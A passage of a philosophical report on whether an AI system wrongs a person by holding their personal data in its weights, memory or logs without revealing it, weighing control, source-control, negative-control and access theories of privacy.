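# Whether an AI model wrongs anyone by holding personal data it never reveals

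## What it means for a model to hold data and never reveal it

AI systems hold personal data, which European law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a diagnosis or a phone number with a name beside it. Companies take in a great deal of it when they train chatbots on text from the web, and they receive more every day from what users type. Much of this data never reaches another person. The ethical question is whether keeping it already wrongs the person it describes, or whether the wrong begins only when someone learns the facts, acts on them or passes them on.

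Suppose a woman named Mira has a chronic illness. In the weights version of her case, she describes the illness on a support forum and adds her phone number so that other patients can call her. A developer later trains a language model on the forum, and the model's weights retain what she wrote. In the memory version, she instead tells an AI assistant about her illness and gives it her number, and the assistant saves both in its memory. In the log version, she tells the assistant the same things and it saves nothing to memory, but the conversation stays in the provider's logs. In all three versions, the system never reveals the data to anyone, and no employee reads it.

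The weights version assumes that training on Mira's post left enough of a trace for the right prompt to retrieve her number. This is a strong assumption, because many posts leave no such trace. How often real posts do is an empirical question.

### Weights, agent memory and logs

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) a little better. The finished model can run without the text and has a set of probabilities instead. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a model that has just read "The dog barked at the" and rates "cat" a likelier continuation than "chair" or "moon". If Mira's number is in the weights, it is there in the same way. Given her name and the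 opening of her post, the model rates the right digits far likelier than any others.

Lemley, a copyright scholar, and Cooper, a computer scientist, are willing to call this storage, but they distinguish it from storage in a text file. One generally can't point to the particular ones and zeros in a model that make up a piece of information, as one can with a file. Even the people who build and train models typically don't know which information a model retains or where.

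Lemley and Cooper quote a 2022 boast by Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, that his company had compressed two billion images, totalling a hundred terabytes, into the image generator Stable Diffusion, a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, which is too little to store a picture, so most of the training material can survive only as general patterns. But the compression is uneven, and the model keeps some items almost intact, which researchers call memorisation.

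European regulators describe the weights in much the same way. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, accepts in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, or weights, even though models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the lower layers of the models studied were most involved in memorisation. The spreading therefore has some structure, but no one could open the weights and find a line about Mira.

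Agent memory is much more ordinary. It consists of notes that an assistant stores about a user and consults in later conversations. Anthropic's assistant Claude keeps these notes as short files sorted by topic, and according to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can read, edit or delete each one. OpenAI's ChatGPT has an older system of separate saved items and a newer one that keeps updating a broader summary. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary a user sees might not include everything the memory can draw on. So Mira could probably find her phone number in such a memory, but its absence from the summary wouldn't prove that the system lacks it.

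Whether the assistant would save Mira's illness depends on the product. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory unless the user turns on a setting. So if the assistant is Claude, the Mira in the memory version chose to have her illness remembered. OpenAI tells its users only that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. That difference will matter to anyone who thinks consent settles the question.

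Logs are the provider's stored copies of conversations and system activity. A log of Mira's conversation holds everything she typed, in her own words and in order, including whatever the assistant did not save to memory. It is the most complete of the three holdings and the easiest for a human to read, if they have permission to open it. For example, under the terms for consumer accounts in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a conversation that the user deletes disappears from her history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days, but one that automated safety systems have flagged as breaking the usage rules may be kept for up to two years.

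Data can also pass between the three stores. An assistant creates memories from conversations, and with both Claude and ChatGPT, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memory made from it. If Mira lets Anthropic use her chats for training, the company may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years, and her data stays in any model already trained on it even if she later changes her mind. One remark about her illness could therefore be in a log, a memory file and a set of weights at once, and deleting any one of these would leave the other two.

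### Holding, access, use and disclosure

"Having" someone's data can mean at least four things, and people can easily switch between them mid-argument.

*Holding* data means storing it in a form from which someone could recover it. *Access* happens when someone learns it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, call this "actual epistemic access", meaning that a person has come to know the information in some way, and the mere ability to look is not enough. *Use* happens when the data affects a decision. *Disclosure* happens when whoever holds the data passes it on.

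Any of the last three can occur without the others. Suppose an engineer opens Mira's log while chasing a bug, reads about her illness and tells no one. That is access without disclosure. Or suppose the provider sends a backup of its logs to a storage firm that never opens it: the data has been passed on and nobody has learned anything. Use can be just as quiet. An assistant with Mira's illness in its memory might suggest a gentler walking route without saying why, and no human being would be any the wiser. (Whether the assistant itself has then "learned" about her illness is a hard question. Access here means access by a person until there is reason to widen it.)

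Existing products already separate these events. ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete its source, so the data is still held. ChatGPT may also use remembered details, such as location or diet, to word a web search. The detail then influences what ChatGPT searches for, and if it appears in the query, it also leaves OpenAI's systems.

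Privacy scholars have classified privacy problems before, though mostly for other purposes. Daniel Solove's legal taxonomy, as summarised by his training company TeachPrivacy, treats the collection, processing and dissemination of data as separate sources of problems. Processing includes storing, searching and using data, so the category is too coarse for Mira's case, in which the data is stored and little or nothing else happens to it. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts privacy incidents involving language models into five types, from leaks of training data to the piecing together of scattered public facts. Each type has a victim and a "data viewer", the party who sees the data. Mira's case has no data viewer, so under this scheme nothing has happened to her yet. That may be right, but the scheme can't establish it, because it only covers cases in which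 something got out.

The phrase "never reveals" therefore rules out only disclosure. A provider could truthfully say that its assistant never reveals Mira's illness while staff read her conversations and the assistant adjusts its advice to suit her condition. Mira's case as described also rules out access by any person, but it leaves open whether the data is used. In the weights version, the data has already been used in a sense, because the developer used her post to adjust the model, and the post may have slightly changed how the model talks to everyone about her illness. But nobody has used it to decide anything about her. An argument that depends on the assistant acting on her illness would require adding that detail to the case, and it would then no longer be about holding data alone.

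### Harm and wrong, condition and right

The question of whether holding Mira's data is "bad for her" covers both whether it harms her, by setting back her interests, and whether it wrongs her, by violating something she is owed. Harms and wrongs usually occur together. If an insurer obtained Mira's diagnosis by stealth and refused to cover her, it would leave her worse off and also wrong her. But either can occur without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old one, which harms its owner without wronging him. A club secretary who casts an absent member's vote exactly as the member would have cast it leaves the member no worse off, but most people would still say that the member has a complaint.

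The distinction between wronging and harming matters because Mira's case excludes the usual ways she could be harmed. No stranger calls her number, and no employer learns of her illness. If wronging her required harming her, anyone who objects to the model holding her data would have to find some setback to her interests, and the case is designed to contain hardly any. If someone can be wronged without being harmed, the objector doesn't need to find a setback, but must explain what the developer owed her and failed to give.

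The other distinction is between privacy as a condition, which a person can have more or less of, and privacy as the object of a moral right, which others may violate. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt give the example of a woman who invites strangers into her home to observe her. She has less privacy than before, but nobody has violated her right to it, because she invited them. Descriptive accounts of privacy define when someone has or loses the condition, and normative accounts define when someone violates the right. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt complain that it is "frustratingly difficult" to tell which kind many authors mean to offer. The confusion matters here because "Mira has lost some privacy" and "someone has violated Mira's right to privacy" can sound like the same accusation.

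They also assume, as most writers do, that Mira can waive her moral right to privacy and that other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. In the memory and log versions, she gave the facts to the provider herself. If she turned on a setting that lets the assistant remember her health, she has arguably waived any complaint about the memory, though perhaps not about a log that is kept longer. In the weights version, she never dealt with the developer. She wrote for fellow patients on a forum, and it is far from obvious that doing so waived her right against a company that later scraped the forum. Catching misuse gives a provider a reason to keep flagged conversations that might outweigh her right, but a provider that keeps them out of carelessness has no such reason.

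The two main theories of privacy differ on whether Mira first loses privacy when facts about her become accessible to someone else or when someone learns them.

### Who might be doing the wrong

When people say that a model wrongs someone, they usually mean that the developer who built it or the operator who runs it does. One of them normally made the choice to train on a forum, switch memory on by default or keep the logs for two years. European data protection law likewise places its duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) repeats that controllers must be able to show that they comply. The developer and the operator may be different companies, and the EDPB considers the case of a firm deploying a model that another firm trained.

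In the weights version, the number of holders can grow well beyond two. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models. If Mira's post had gone into such a model, every downloaded copy would contain whatever trace of her the original did, and the people running those copies would not know it was there. They are hard to blame in the way one might blame the developer, who at least chose the training data. But if holding the data is enough to wrong her, everyone running a copy wrongs her too.

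On the ordinary view, only something that can owe a duty can wrong anyone. Most people would not say that a set of weights owes Mira anything, so the model might seem to be the one party that can't be at fault. An assistant that decides for itself what to write in its memory fits that view less well. Whether such a system could ever be a wrongdoer in its own right is an open question, but the developer and the operator are answerable for their own choices either way.

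## Two theories of privacy: control and access

Nobody has read about Mira's illness, but some people could. On the control theory, she may already have lost some privacy, because she can no longer determine who accesses her information. The access theory holds that she loses none until someone accesses it. Philosophers have debated the two theories since the early 1970s.

The disagreement became public in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British signals intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, were collecting internet and phone data in bulk. Analysts searched this material for whatever interested them and left most of it unread. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the US senator Rand Paul called the practice a breach of privacy. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said that its programmes protected Americans' privacy. Macnish (2018), in *Government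 Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, suggested that the two sides were using different definitions. If privacy is control, the agencies invaded the privacy of whole populations, whereas if it is access, they invaded only the privacy of the people whose messages an analyst opened. An AI provider's logs are a similar archive, most of which employees presumably never open.

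### One extra condition

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt state each account as a set of conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a violation of the moral right to privacy. Slightly reworded, their first formulations are:

- Control account: someone violates A's right to privacy if and only if A has involuntarily lost control over unwanted access to personal information about her.
- Access account: someone violates A's right to privacy if and only if (1) A has involuntarily lost that control, and (2) someone actually accesses the information.

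On the control account, a person's privacy is violated when they lose control of their information. The access account also requires that someone has looked at it. Every violation on the access account is therefore a violation on the control account too, and the two accounts can differ only when a person has lost control but nobody has looked. Mira's case is of this kind, if she has lost control at all.

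The two accounts share a condition and therefore its faults, so Mainz and Uhrenfeldt make the same repairs to both. They drop the word "unwanted" because of a case in which a woman rehearses an apology to a friend while the person she has hurt eavesdrops out of spite. The woman is relieved to learn that she no longer has to apologise face to face, so the intrusion was in a sense welcome, but the eavesdropper still violated her right. They also require that the loss of control result from an act for which another agent is responsible. Their example, from the control theorist Adam Moore, is a gust of wind that knocks down a couple's front door and carries their quiet quarrel across the street to a neighbour washing his car. The couple have lost control and the neighbour has heard them, but nobody has violated their right to privacy. This requirement wouldn't excuse the developer in the weights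 version, who chose to train on the forum.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also explain why being able to look at someone's information can't count as accessing it. If it did, the access account would become a kind of control account, because people have, in one sense, already lost control of information that others can reach.

### The neighbour with the X-ray device

In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that her neighbour invents a device for looking through walls. Going home and shutting the door no longer keeps him from seeing her, so she has lost control over who can look at her. But she wrote that he doesn't violate her right to privacy until he points the device at her house. If she is right, losing control isn't enough for a violation.

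William Parent retold the story in 1983 with two changes. Thomson had asked about the right to privacy, but Parent asked about the condition of privacy. His inventor also goes further than hers, and has already focused the device on the house but refuses to look. Parent concludes that the person inside still has her privacy and that her lack of control only threatens it. If "train" only means "aim", Parent's inventor has already violated the right to privacy by Thomson's test, even though his neighbour hasn't yet lost any privacy.

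Philosophers now call these threatened loss cases. In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, Menges (2020) describes them as cases where personal information about A is readily available to B, and B knows this and could easily learn the information but does not. Mira's log fits well, because the provider knows that it keeps conversations and the right employee could open hers. The memory version fits too. The weights version fits badly, because the developer does not know that the weights contain her number, and retrieving it would take a prompt nobody has thought to write. So an access theorist who finds no loss of privacy in the X-ray case should find it even easier to say the same about the weights.

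A control theorist can accept the result and insist that a neighbour who could watch at any moment has already diminished one's privacy. Menges mentions this option without taking it. But burglars are able to break into most houses, as the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman observed, and if that ability were enough to take away privacy, almost nobody would have any at home. The other reply is that critics have picked the wrong kind of control.

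### The diary in the coffee shop

Macnish gives the case closest to Mira's. He leaves his diary on a table in a coffee shop, comes back half an hour later and finds it in front of a stranger. She explains that she saw him leave without it, kept it shut and made sure nobody else could read it. He concludes that he has lost no privacy, though the diary was out of his control for thirty minutes. He adds that a stranger who hasn't read it could still blackmail him by pretending she had, but that is a point about harm. If he is right that he lost no privacy, the possession-based view is false, at least as a view about the condition of privacy, because the stranger possessed a complete and legible record of his private life.

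Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agree that the stranger violated nothing, but they deny that this is because she didn't read the diary. Suppose a storm blows the diary out of a badly zipped bag and it lands open on the pavement. A passer-by picks it up for its owner and can't help reading a few lines. The passer-by has accessed the information, but there is still no violation. In both cases, no other agent was responsible for the loss of control. The owner forgot the diary in the first case and left his bag open in the second.

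This reply is only half successful. The access account makes both conditions necessary, so an access theorist can say that the storm case fails one of them and the coffee shop case fails both. The cases also seem to differ in the condition of privacy, in the way Macnish needs. The man in the storm has a little less privacy than he had that morning, because a stranger now knows something from his diary, while the man in the coffee shop has as much as before.

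A more awkward objection is that governments deliberately collect people's emails rather than finding them left in cafés. AI developers also deliberately collect text from the web. Macnish answers with the example of a spy who points a laser microphone at a couple's window to pick up their conversation. The couple suspect something and play music against the glass, so the spy hears nothing useful. Macnish grants that the spy has done wrong, not least by trying to listen, but holds that he hasn't violated the couple's informational privacy. An access theorist can therefore still object to collecting data that nobody reads, but has to explain why it is wrong on grounds other than a violation of informational privacy.

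### Inness's defence of control

Macnish's main opponent is Julie Inness, whose *Privacy, Intimacy, and Isolation* (1992) he considers the most thorough defence of the control account. Inness holds that privacy gives a person control over the line between public and private in certain parts of their life. She thinks this fits how people talk and feel about privacy better than the access account does.

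People talk of enjoying their privacy, which suggests that it is good. But if privacy were merely the absence of access by others, Robinson Crusoe had enormous privacy on his island, and his rescuer took some away. Inness finds it hard to picture Crusoe being thankful for that privacy. Macnish replies that she has counted every fact about Crusoe as private, whereas a rescuer who notices his new beard hasn't learned anything private. Inness restricts her own account to intimate matters, and she gives no reason why an access theorist can't do the same. Macnish also doubts that privacy is always good, since it shields people who beat their spouses.

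Inness also objects that the access account doesn't allow for sharing privacy. She says that when she lets a trusted friend read a personal letter, she shares her privacy with the friend without losing any. Macnish thinks she does lose some, in exchange for intimacy that she values more. It is hard to see what could settle the disagreement, because both descriptions fit everything that happens between the friends.

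Inness's remaining argument bears directly on cases of threatened loss. A woman sees a peeping Tom at her bedroom window and hides under the bed before he sees her. Two friends notice that someone is trying to overhear them and retreat into a closet. An access theorist has to say that these are only threatened violations, since the snoops don't see the woman or hear the friends. Inness thinks they are actual violations, because people have had to conceal themselves in a place that was supposed to be under their own control. Macnish accepts that the peeping Tom has invaded a private space by looking into the room, but not that having to hide is itself a loss of privacy. If two friends at a crowded party put off a conversation because a stranger is standing too close, they have had to adjust their plans, but the stranger has violated nothing. Someone hiding in the closet would shout "You are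 invading my privacy" rather than "You are threatening my privacy" simply because it is quicker and more forceful.

Whoever is right about the closet, the argument doesn't carry over easily to Mira. The people Inness describes know that someone is after them, and she objects to what they have to do about it. In the weights version, Mira has never heard of the model and isn't hiding from anyone. The argument would fit a user who stops mentioning her health because she knows that an assistant's provider keeps logs, but her complaint would be about having to watch what she types, not just about the log.

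### The tap on an unused phone

Critics of the control account rely on the X-ray device, and Mainz and Uhrenfeldt defend the account with a case of their own. Smith secretly taps the telephone of his neighbour Jones, using a device that doesn't infringe Jones's property rights. Jones is away for several months, so nobody uses the phone and Smith learns nothing. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt say that Smith has still clearly violated Jones's right to privacy. If they are right, a violation doesn't require access, and the access account is false.

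An access theorist might say that Smith did learn something, that nobody was using the phone. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt answer that the verdict would be the same if the tap had malfunctioned and told Smith nothing. Another reply, which Mainz (2021) makes in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, is that Smith only attempted to violate Jones's right. Mainz had used the same case against the access account a year earlier. Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, keeps the emphasis on access but suggests that a right to privacy could also protect people against substantial risks of access. A hacker who unlocks someone's cloud storage would then violate her right even if no one ever looks inside. Lundgren presents this as a way to explain the control theorist's intuitions and leaves open whether to adopt it.

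The intuition about Smith is strong, and "attempted violation" seems a fair description of what he did. But the case supports the possession-based view less than it may appear to. Smith holds no information about Jones's conversations, because there were none. He only tried to get some. At most, then, the case shows that trying can be enough for a violation. In Mira's case, the data is there but nobody is trying to see it. One can accept everything Mainz and Uhrenfeldt say about the phone and still think that Mira has no grounds for complaint.

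### Positive, negative and republican control

So far, "control" has meant several things at once. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt separate three of them, modelled on three ideas of freedom in political philosophy.

Positive control is the power to give someone information. A man who wants to tell a colleague about his sex life lacks this power if the colleague plugs his ears. Nobody thinks the colleague has violated the man's privacy, so a control theory of privacy should not rely on this kind of control.

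A person has republican control over information only when others are unable to get it. The name comes from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, on which a slave with a kindly master is still unfree because the master could interfere, even if he never does. In the same way, Thomson loses republican control as soon as her neighbour has a working device, whether or not he uses it.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt first define negative control as the ability to stop someone who is trying to get the information. They argue that a control theorist should care only about this kind of control. The X-ray inventor hasn't tried to look at anything, so his neighbour has lost republican control but not negative control, and the control account no longer implies a violation. They treat the coffee shop diary the same way. Smith, however, is trying to listen and Jones can't stop him, so Jones loses negative control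 and the account implies a violation, which is the result they want.

Of these, only republican control supports the possession-based view, because anyone who holds a readable record can read it. But it also applies where nobody holds a record. The X-ray inventor deprives his neighbour of republican control, and so does a burglar who could force her door. Anyone who thinks that holding Mira's data is already a violation, but that being able to burgle her house is not, therefore needs another reason to single out records. One reason might be that someone who holds a record has already taken every step needed to read it except looking at it.

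### Leeway and source control

Menges divides control differently, borrowing from the debate about free will. John Locke described a man who gladly stays in a room with someone whose company he enjoys, not knowing that the door is locked. He couldn't have left, but staying was still his own doing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt later built similar but more elaborate cases, in which a hidden manipulator is ready to force a person's decision but never needs to. People in these cases lack what Menges calls leeway control, the ability to choose effectively between doing something and not doing it. They still have source control, because what they do comes from them in the right way.

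Menges then changes the coffee shop story to match, so that the stranger has firmly decided to read the last entry by three o'clock and is too strong for the owner to stop her. At five to three the owner comes back, unaware of her plan, says he has been worried about his memory and asks her to read what he wrote that morning, which she does. The owner had no effective choice about whether she would learn what was in the entry, but she learned it because he wanted her to. Menges thinks the owner has kept his privacy. He proposes that privacy is source control, meaning that a person has privacy about a piece of information if and only if, if it flows to others at all, that person is the right kind of source of the flow.

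Menges leaves open what makes someone the right kind of source. One model he suggests, based on medical consent, would require that the person intends the information to flow, understands what is at stake and lets it happen voluntarily. In *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, also from 2020, Menges illustrates the view with another model, in which she must want the information to flow and also want to have that desire.

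The "if" in Menges's definition refers only to flows that actually happen, so an unread record makes no difference to source control. Mira doesn't lack source control merely because she would be the wrong kind of source if her number one day came out of the model. This reading fits the original diary case, where Menges says the owner lost no privacy, even though a stranger who opened the diary would have been reading it without the owner's consent. *Convergence of the source control and actual access accounts of privacy* (Asgarinia, 2023) quotes him applying this to mass surveillance, where he says that no information flows to another agent until somebody accesses the data and learns from it.

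So a person can hold that privacy is control and still reject the possession-based view. Most older control accounts seem to imply that view, because they define control as leeway. The American lawyer Charles Fried, for example, described someone who enjoys privacy as able to "grant or deny access to others". But a source control theorist and an access theorist will say the same about Mira as long as nobody looks.

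The two theories disagree about cases where someone looks with permission. If Mira asks a support engineer to read her log, she loses some privacy on the access account and none on the source control account. Menges regards this as a strength of his view. He says that when the philosopher Peter Railton spoke about his depression in a public lecture, Railton shared something private without losing any privacy. Parent had long before used the same kind of example against control theorists. He argued that a man who freely tells a friend everything about himself is exercising control while plainly giving up privacy.

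Mainz sides with Parent and imagines a town whose residents are all wiretapped against their will. One day they choose to move into glass houses, and the people who used to listen in now stand outside, watching and hearing everything. If the residents are the right kind of source of what the onlookers learn, source control implies that the move took them from no privacy to full privacy. That is very hard to believe, which is a serious problem for source control as a general theory, but it doesn't affect what the theory implies about records nobody reads.

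Asgarinia thinks the two theories agree in every case once each is suitably revised, but for different reasons. One revision concerns inference. A woman donates her DNA to a study of a common disease, and a researcher infers from it that she has a rare disorder she wanted to keep private. She was the source of the DNA, but she never meant to share what the researcher inferred, so Asgarinia counts this as a loss of privacy. By the same reasoning, Mira would lose privacy if a provider's employee read her notes and guessed at a diagnosis she had never mentioned, even if she had agreed to let staff read the notes.

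### Does negative control survive?

Negative control was supposed to let control theorists avoid the X-ray case while still counting the wiretap as a violation. In *Why ‘Negative Control’ is a Dead End*, Munch (2021) gives Jones a device that alerts him to the tap and would shut it down at the push of a button, which he doesn't push. Smith still seems to violate Jones's right, even though Jones could have stopped him all along and so never lost negative control. An assault victim who could have fought off her attacker but didn't has still had her rights violated, and Munch thinks the same is true of Jones. A violation therefore doesn't require a loss of negative control. Lundgren independently made almost the same objection, using the example of a machine that blocks the tap.

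Munch also points out an odd consequence of the original definition. If A has negative control only when B is attempting access, then other people would deprive her of that control if they all left her alone.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, accept these as real counterexamples and adapt a definition from Mainz's paper. On the new version, A has negative control with respect to B if B makes no attempt, or if B's attempt fails because of A's countermeasures, B's incompetence or random circumstances. This removes the oddity and also deals with the unpushed button, since Smith's attempt doesn't fail and so Jones loses negative control.

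Taken literally, the new definition conflicts with Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's own test case. In the original story, Smith fails because Jones happens to be away, which looks like a random circumstance if anything does. The definition therefore implies that Jones keeps his negative control and Smith violates nothing, yet in the same reply they still call the case a paradigm of a privacy violation. They say they are borrowing only parts of the definition, so they could leave out the clause about chance. Mainz included that clause to deal with a snoop whom lightning kills just before he looks, and who surely hasn't diminished anyone's privacy. It might be more acceptable to say that the snoop violated someone's right. But Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also say that if Jones jams the tap, Smith plausibly hasn't violated his right, and it would be strange if Smith violated it when Jones was on holiday but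 not when Jones jammed the tap.

Mainz makes a different argument, that a negative control account of the condition of privacy turns into the access account. According to that paper, a person can lose negative control only if someone tries to get her information and succeeds, or if she voluntarily lets someone have it. In both cases someone has accessed it. The two accounts therefore agree in every possible case, and an access theorist can say that access, not the loss of control, explains why she has less privacy. To resist this argument, a control theorist needs a case in which someone loses privacy although nobody learns anything. Appealing to what others are able to do would bring back republican control and its X-ray problem. The wiretap case doesn't help either, if Smith has only made an attempt.

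The doctoral thesis *I Know What You'll Do Next Summer* (Mainz, 2021) combines the two theories. It holds that how much privacy a person has depends on what access others have, while the right to privacy is a matter of negative control. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt defend the combination with a good comparison to a stolen car. The thief possesses the car, but the owner has the right to control it, so a right defined by control can be a right to something that isn't defined by control. But in a footnote they add that nobody can violate the right to privacy without a loss of privacy. If privacy is a matter of access, then there is no violation in the wiretap case, because Smith gets nothing.

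Munch suggests that the only kind of control at stake in all these cases may be normative control, the power to decide, by giving or withholding permission, whether someone else's conduct wrongs you. Smith can't take this power from Jones with a wiretap. But it comes with any right that a person can waive, so it doesn't distinguish privacy from other such rights. It does draw attention to what Mira permitted, since the wiretap and X-ray cases mostly leave out permission.

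### Possessing a record and possessing knowledge

The word "possession" can be confusing because it can mean having a record or knowing what is in it. A stranger with a shut diary possesses a record. If she reads it, she also possesses knowledge, which she keeps after returning the diary. Parent defined privacy in terms of knowledge. Roughly, a person has privacy when others do not possess undocumented personal knowledge about her. Mainz gives this kind of definition in two parts, that the fact is undocumented and that the other person doesn't know it. Although Parent's definition uses the word "possess", it doesn't support the possession-based view, because someone who holds an unread record doesn't know what is in it.

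Macnish lists Parent among the control theorists, as do Mainz and Uhrenfeldt. This looks like a mistake, because Parent uses his version of the X-ray case to argue against control accounts, and he wrote that control definitions "should be jettisoned".

Parent used "undocumented" to mean that a fact isn't already on the public record. If a patients' forum that anyone can read counts as a public record, then Mira's illness stopped being private in his sense when she posted about it, before any developer was involved. He probably wouldn't have counted a forum post, since he had newspapers and court documents in mind.

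### Is training an attempt to access?

On the negative control account, the answer in the weights version depends on whether the developer attempted to access Mira's information. Mainz admits in a footnote that the account needs a definition of an attempt, but leaves that for another occasion, saying only that trying to read a neighbour's mind to learn his health records might not count.

There is some reason to think that training on personal data counts as an attempt to access it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt say that the NSA violated citizens' right to privacy by storing their data, even if no employee ever looks at it. They also say, in answer to Thomson, that being able to look at data does not violate this right without an attempt to access it. These claims are consistent only if collecting the data was itself such an attempt. If copying everything within reach was an attempt when the NSA did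 it, it may also be one when a developer copies a whole forum.

The difference is the collector's purpose. The agency gathered messages so that analysts could search them and find out what people had written. The developer wants a model that writes well and knows something about the illness. Mira's name and number don't help with that, and the company would probably prefer that the model had not kept them. In the ordinary sense of "attempt", people attempt only what they mean to do. A type designer who scans thousands of private letters to draw a new typeface uses every page but isn't attempting to find out what the writers said.

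On balance, ordinary training is not an attempt to access Mira's information, but it would be if the developer scraped the forum to learn about the people on it. Other activities around training come closer to being attempts. An employee who opens a sample of the scraped text to check its quality means to read whatever is there. A researcher who prompts the finished model for phone numbers is certainly making an attempt, even if the model gives her none.

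The account also requires that Mira lost control involuntarily, but she chose to post on the forum. In one of Moore's cases, a couple fight so loudly with the windows open that people in the street can hear. Moore says they have waived their right, and Mainz and Uhrenfeldt add that the couple still have control, because they could close the windows. Mira is like a couple who can close the windows only after someone has recorded them, because deleting her post keeps later visitors from reading it but has no effect on a model that has already trained on it.

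### The accounts applied to Mira

The verdicts in the table are this report's own applications of these accounts, which do not mention Mira's case. "Loss" refers to the condition of privacy and "violation" to the right to privacy. As before, the table assumes that some prompt would retrieve her number from the weights and that no person has seen any of the data.

| Account | Weights version | Memory version | Log version |
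|---|---|---|---|
| Leeway control | Loss: she can't choose whether someone retrieves her number | Partial loss: she can delete the notes, but can't keep staff from opening them before she does | Partial loss: she can delete the conversation, but the provider may keep a flagged one |
| Republican control | Loss, because someone is able to retrieve it | Loss, because staff are able to read the notes | Loss, and the most complete record is the one at risk |
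| Source control (Menges) | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Negative control (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt) | No violation, unless training counts as an attempt | No violation | No violation unless someone tries to read it |
| Access (Macnish) | No loss and no violation | No loss and no violation | No loss and no violation |
| Undocumented knowledge (Parent) | No loss from the model, and perhaps an earlier one from the post | No loss | No loss |

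Leeway and republican control usually go together, but they rank the three versions of Mira's case differently. Leeway depends on what Mira can do, and she can do least about the weights. She has the least republican control in the log version, because that control depends on what other people can do and the log is the easiest of the three for them to read. A loss in the memory or log version may not violate Mira's right if she waived it.

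Every "no loss" entry in the table depends on the assumption that only a person can gain access. If an assistant could count as learning about Mira's illness, the entry for the memory version would be the first to change, because the assistant consults its notes about her when they talk.

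## Whether a machine can be the one who gains access

If software can gain access, Mira has already lost some privacy on the access account, because the assistant in the memory version consults its notes about her and the training program in the weights version went through her whole forum post. The usual argument that software can't gain access goes as follows:

1. Someone gains access to information only by understanding it.
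2. Automated systems do not understand the information they process.
3. Therefore, automated processing alone diminishes nobody's privacy.

American officials and judges used a version of this argument before philosophers worked it out. In December 2005, President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the NSA to listen in on communications between the United States and other countries without court orders. Richard Posner, a federal judge, defended mass surveillance in a *Washington Post* op-ed, which the TeachPrivacy blog quotes. He wrote that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because "a computer is not a sentient being". Posner thought that having computers sift the messages first protected people by keeping most of their messages away from human readers.

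*Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (Müller 2009) quotes a similar remark by Charles Fried, who asked whether "impersonal, computerized screening" truly violates anyone's privacy. The question is odd coming from Fried, who had described privacy as the power to grant or deny access, because the callers could not deny the agency access. Google used the same argument when it answered questions about Gmail by saying that no humans were reading its users' mail. The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* calls this the "Google defense".

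Macnish made the philosophical version of this argument in 2020. He defined informational privacy in terms of actual access by someone who can understand what the information means, and concluded that automated systems without understanding can't reduce it by themselves. He still considers mass surveillance deeply problematic, but mostly for reasons other than privacy.

Posner and Macnish give different reasons. A cat is sentient but can sit on an open diary without learning anything from it, so sentience can't be enough for access. Macnish's requirement explains why the cat doesn't gain access, and why a stranger who leafs through a diary in a language she can't read learns almost nothing about its owner.

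A machine can still disturb people without understanding them. In *Peeping HALs*, Calo (2010) describes research showing that people react to humanlike machines as though someone were there, and worries that such machines will leave people with too little solitude. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and was troubled that users treated it as a person. But a convincing dummy in the corner of a bedroom could spoil someone's solitude in the same way without having any information about them. An access theorist can therefore accept all of Calo's claims about solitude and still keep the first premise.

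### Müller's dilemma

Müller also accepts the first premise, that nobody's privacy is violated unless someone understands the information. But he objects that real surveillance never ends with a machine that doesn't understand the data. If the analysing machine understands the data, it has itself breached people's privacy. Otherwise, a human has to complete the analysis, and that person breaches their privacy.

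When Müller wrote this, he had good evidence that humans were needed. Software that searches for terrorists produces many false positives because terrorists are rare and the search has to be wide. He cites a press report of an American list of 325,000 names, which officials said represented just over 200,000 people. Even supporters of data mining told governments not to act on its results without a human check.

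But the human checks only what the machine has flagged. If a program discards Mira's emails as uninteresting, nobody understands them, and by Müller's own premise she has lost nothing. His argument therefore applies only to people whose data is flagged, and Posner was talking about everyone else. Müller also objects that any use of personal data without permission violates the right to privacy, but this assumes that privacy is control over one's data, so it would convince few access theorists.

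The dilemma also depends on an outdated assumption that a machine without understanding can't complete a task on its own. Companies now let software make many decisions from start to finish. If such a system understands nothing, the dilemma gives no reason to think it has breached anyone's privacy.

### Software as part of the organisation

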